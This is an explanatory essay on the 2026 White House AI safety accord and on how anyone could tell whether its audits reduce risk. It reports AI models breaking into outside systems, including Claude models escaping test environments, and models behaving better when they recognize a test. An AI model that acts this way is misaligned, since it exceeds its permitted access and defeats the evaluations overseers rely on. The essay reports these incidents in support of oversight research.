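President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and a sixth listed in some places as xAI and in others as SpaceX. Elon Musk signed as the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

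The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
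3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord has no legal force. It sets no penalties, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

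In December the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

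Under the accord, companies commit to being audited, but they are not yet certified. No outside body has to state that a company meets a common standard, and the auditors report to the company's own board.

### Everyone joined at once

Even the accord's effect on the companies' conduct is uncertain because, as Rugaber and colleagues note, they were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. If a company would have hired the same auditor anyway, the accord had no effect on that company, however useful the audit is.

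Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed the accord, but did not sign it. They would make a poor comparison group because they chose to stay out and because they sell models made by signatories, so a flaw that an auditor finds at OpenAI or Anthropic could also be fixed in their products. Chinese developers also stayed out, but they work under different laws and may copy safety methods that US companies publish.

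Comparing the signatories with their own past doesn't isolate the accord's effect either. The accord followed a run of hacking incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. If incidents become rarer in 2027, the reason may be that the alarm that led companies to sign also made them more careful, and would have done so even without auditors.

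The models will also have changed by then. Suppose audits cut the risk from any given model by 20%, but the next generation would be twice as dangerous without them. Risk then rises by 60% (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). Even a researcher who could measure that rise exactly couldn't tell that the audits helped unless they also knew how dangerous the new models would have been without audits.

### The rule of three

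Catastrophes are also too rare to count. Suppose the six signatories go five years without one, which gives 30 firm-years. If each company has the same chance *p* of a catastrophe every year, and the companies' risks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that would produce a record this clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 9.5%

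The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If no events occur in *n* firm-years, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30 firm-years, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ 30, or 10% a year.

Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be consistent with an annual risk per company of anywhere from zero to almost 10%. At the top of that range, the six companies together would have a 45% chance of at least one catastrophe each year. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take 300 firm-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years for six companies, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 500 years.

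Even these figures are optimistic. The companies use similar methods and face the same attackers, so one weakness could affect them all. If they would all fail together or not at all, they count as a single case, and five safe years leave an upper bound of 45% for each company. The calculation also assumes constant risk, but five safe years with weaker models are little evidence that a stronger model will be safe in year six.

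The rule of three puts an upper limit on the risk but can't show whether audits reduced it. Under the assumptions of the Connecticut calculation, detecting a cut in annual risk from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 firm-years per group. With three audited and three unaudited companies, that would take nearly 1,600 years, and researchers would expect about 70 catastrophes in that time.

Near misses are more common. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. But the companies detected or disclosed these cases, so better monitoring under the accord could raise the count. It is also unclear how much a fall in near misses would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

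### Whether state laws could supply a comparison

Three state laws from 2026 deal with audits more directly than the accord does. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes them. The group advocates for such laws, and its staff gave input on the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it does |
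|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | Requires an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results |
| California SB 813 | Independent verification organizations | Has a state agency convene working groups to set their standards and procedures |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts AI audits | Creates a state registry and bans unregistered auditors |

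The California laws don't require developers to hire an auditor, so they don't create a group of audited developers. The Illinois law does, but developers generally release the same model in every state. If an audit under Illinois law leads to a safer model, people in Indiana get it too, so comparing the two states would show no difference.

A before-and-after comparison of SB 315 would have the same problems as one of the accord. SB 315 also makes developers publish a safety framework, update it every year and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new model, so researchers could not tell which requirement caused a change.

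If a law required audits only for developers above a certain size, researchers could in principle compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it, as with a certifier's pass mark. But there might be only one or two developers on each side, and a company near the threshold could avoid the audit by training a slightly smaller model.

The average effect of required audits can also differ from that of voluntary ones. In the invented industry of 40 careful and 60 careless firms, suppose that audits prevent half an incident a year at each careful firm and two at each careless one. If 30 careful and 10 careless firms volunteer, audits prevent an average of 0.88 incidents per volunteer. A law that covers all 100 firms prevents 1.4 per firm, because it reaches the careless firms that stayed out. Required audits could also prevent fewer incidents per firm than voluntary ones, since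 a company that resents an audit may do no more than the law demands. Required audits in Illinois could therefore work even if voluntary audits under the accord do not, so results from one would not show whether the other works.

Most of the signatories will probably have to undergo yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 once the law's requirements apply. From then on, those signatories would be audited even without the accord, so the accord's effect on them is only what its own audits and board committees add.

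### Faults found and faults fixed

The audits can reduce risk only if auditors find faults that the company didn't know about, or push it to fix the ones it did, and the fixes work. Researchers can still learn whether this happens.

Each company could give an outside party a dated list of the faults it knows about before it starts preparing for the audit. The list would help show which of the auditor's findings were new to the company. Without it, a company embarrassed by a finding could claim to have known already. The list should predate the preparation because the company may fix some faults because an auditor is coming.

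An audit may find nothing because the company is safe or because the auditor is weak. Outside researchers could test the auditor by planting faults, such as a monitor that fails to record certain commands, in a copy of the company's systems. Suppose the auditor finds 6 of 20 planted faults and 3 real ones. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the auditor catches about 30% of them, so there were probably about 10 real faults, of which the auditor missed 7. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, but it is more informative than the count of three real faults alone.

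If an auditor reports 40 serious faults and the company marks 36 as fixed, someone outside the company should retest all 36. The retest should include tests the company has not seen, because developers can train a model to handle the exact prompts in an audit report without changing how it behaves on other prompts.

Blind outside tests can then show whether the models themselves improve. Testers could give each new model the same kinds of tasks in a simulated network and count how often it breaks into systems it has no permission to use. Detecting a fall from 5% to 3% would take about 1,500 tasks per model, which is feasible, unlike waiting for catastrophes. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A model that recognizes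 a test may also behave better than it would in use.

Test results could also improve for reasons unrelated to the audits. To test for this, each of the six companies could choose at random which of its controls to have audited first. If each company divided its controls into ten areas, such as protection against model theft or monitoring of coding agents, and its auditor examined five of them in the first year, researchers could compare how much test results improved in the 30 audited areas and the 30 unaudited ones.

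The lottery should exclude the most dangerous areas, because companies should not delay auditing them. As with a lottery inside one driverless car operator, comparing audited and unaudited areas would understate the benefit if a fix in one area helps another. It would overstate the benefit if staff neglect the unaudited areas to prepare for the auditor. Even a clear result would measure the effect on test failures rather than on catastrophes.

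### How much a favorable verdict is worth

An auditor with access to a company's internal records can find weaknesses that other outsiders would miss. But if the auditor concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low, the value of that conclusion depends on whether the audit would have detected a high risk.

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an audit's result should change the estimated chance that the risk is high. Suppose that chance is 20% before the audit, and that the audit would give a result of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low. If it would also give that result 60% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to 14%. If it would do so 10% of the time, the chance falls to 3%.

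The verdict also goes out of date quickly. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, its safety is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

### Who counts as independent

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out major risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and face independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate.

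Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from such rules, but the gap in the accord is real. It is less clear whether accreditation would improve the audits. It could keep out unqualified firms, but it could also exclude research groups that specialize in testing models if it rewards experience with corporate controls more than knowledge of how models behave. Desai argues that audits need both kinds of expertise.

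Desai also praises a joint product from AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, and AIUC, which offers a certificate for AI agents. The product combines an established review of a company's controls with technical tests that auditors repeat every quarter. Frequent retesting suits products that change quickly, though both organizations have an interest in selling it.

Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. It points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. The example also supports the view that reputation is not enough to keep auditors reliable, because the fear of collapse did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts.

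Other critics doubt that better auditors would be enough. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who says that reducing the risks will take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump has questioned whether outsiders can audit the models at all, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

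Although there are only six companies, they could test how independent their auditors are, because each audit will contain many separate conclusions. A second team that the company neither chose nor paid could recheck a random sample of these, as engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. If the second team kept finding serious faults in controls that the first auditor had approved, that would be good evidence that the first auditor was too lenient or not skilled enough. To tell which, the second team would need to see the auditor's working notes as well as the final report, since a lenient auditor may have found the fault and left it out of the report.
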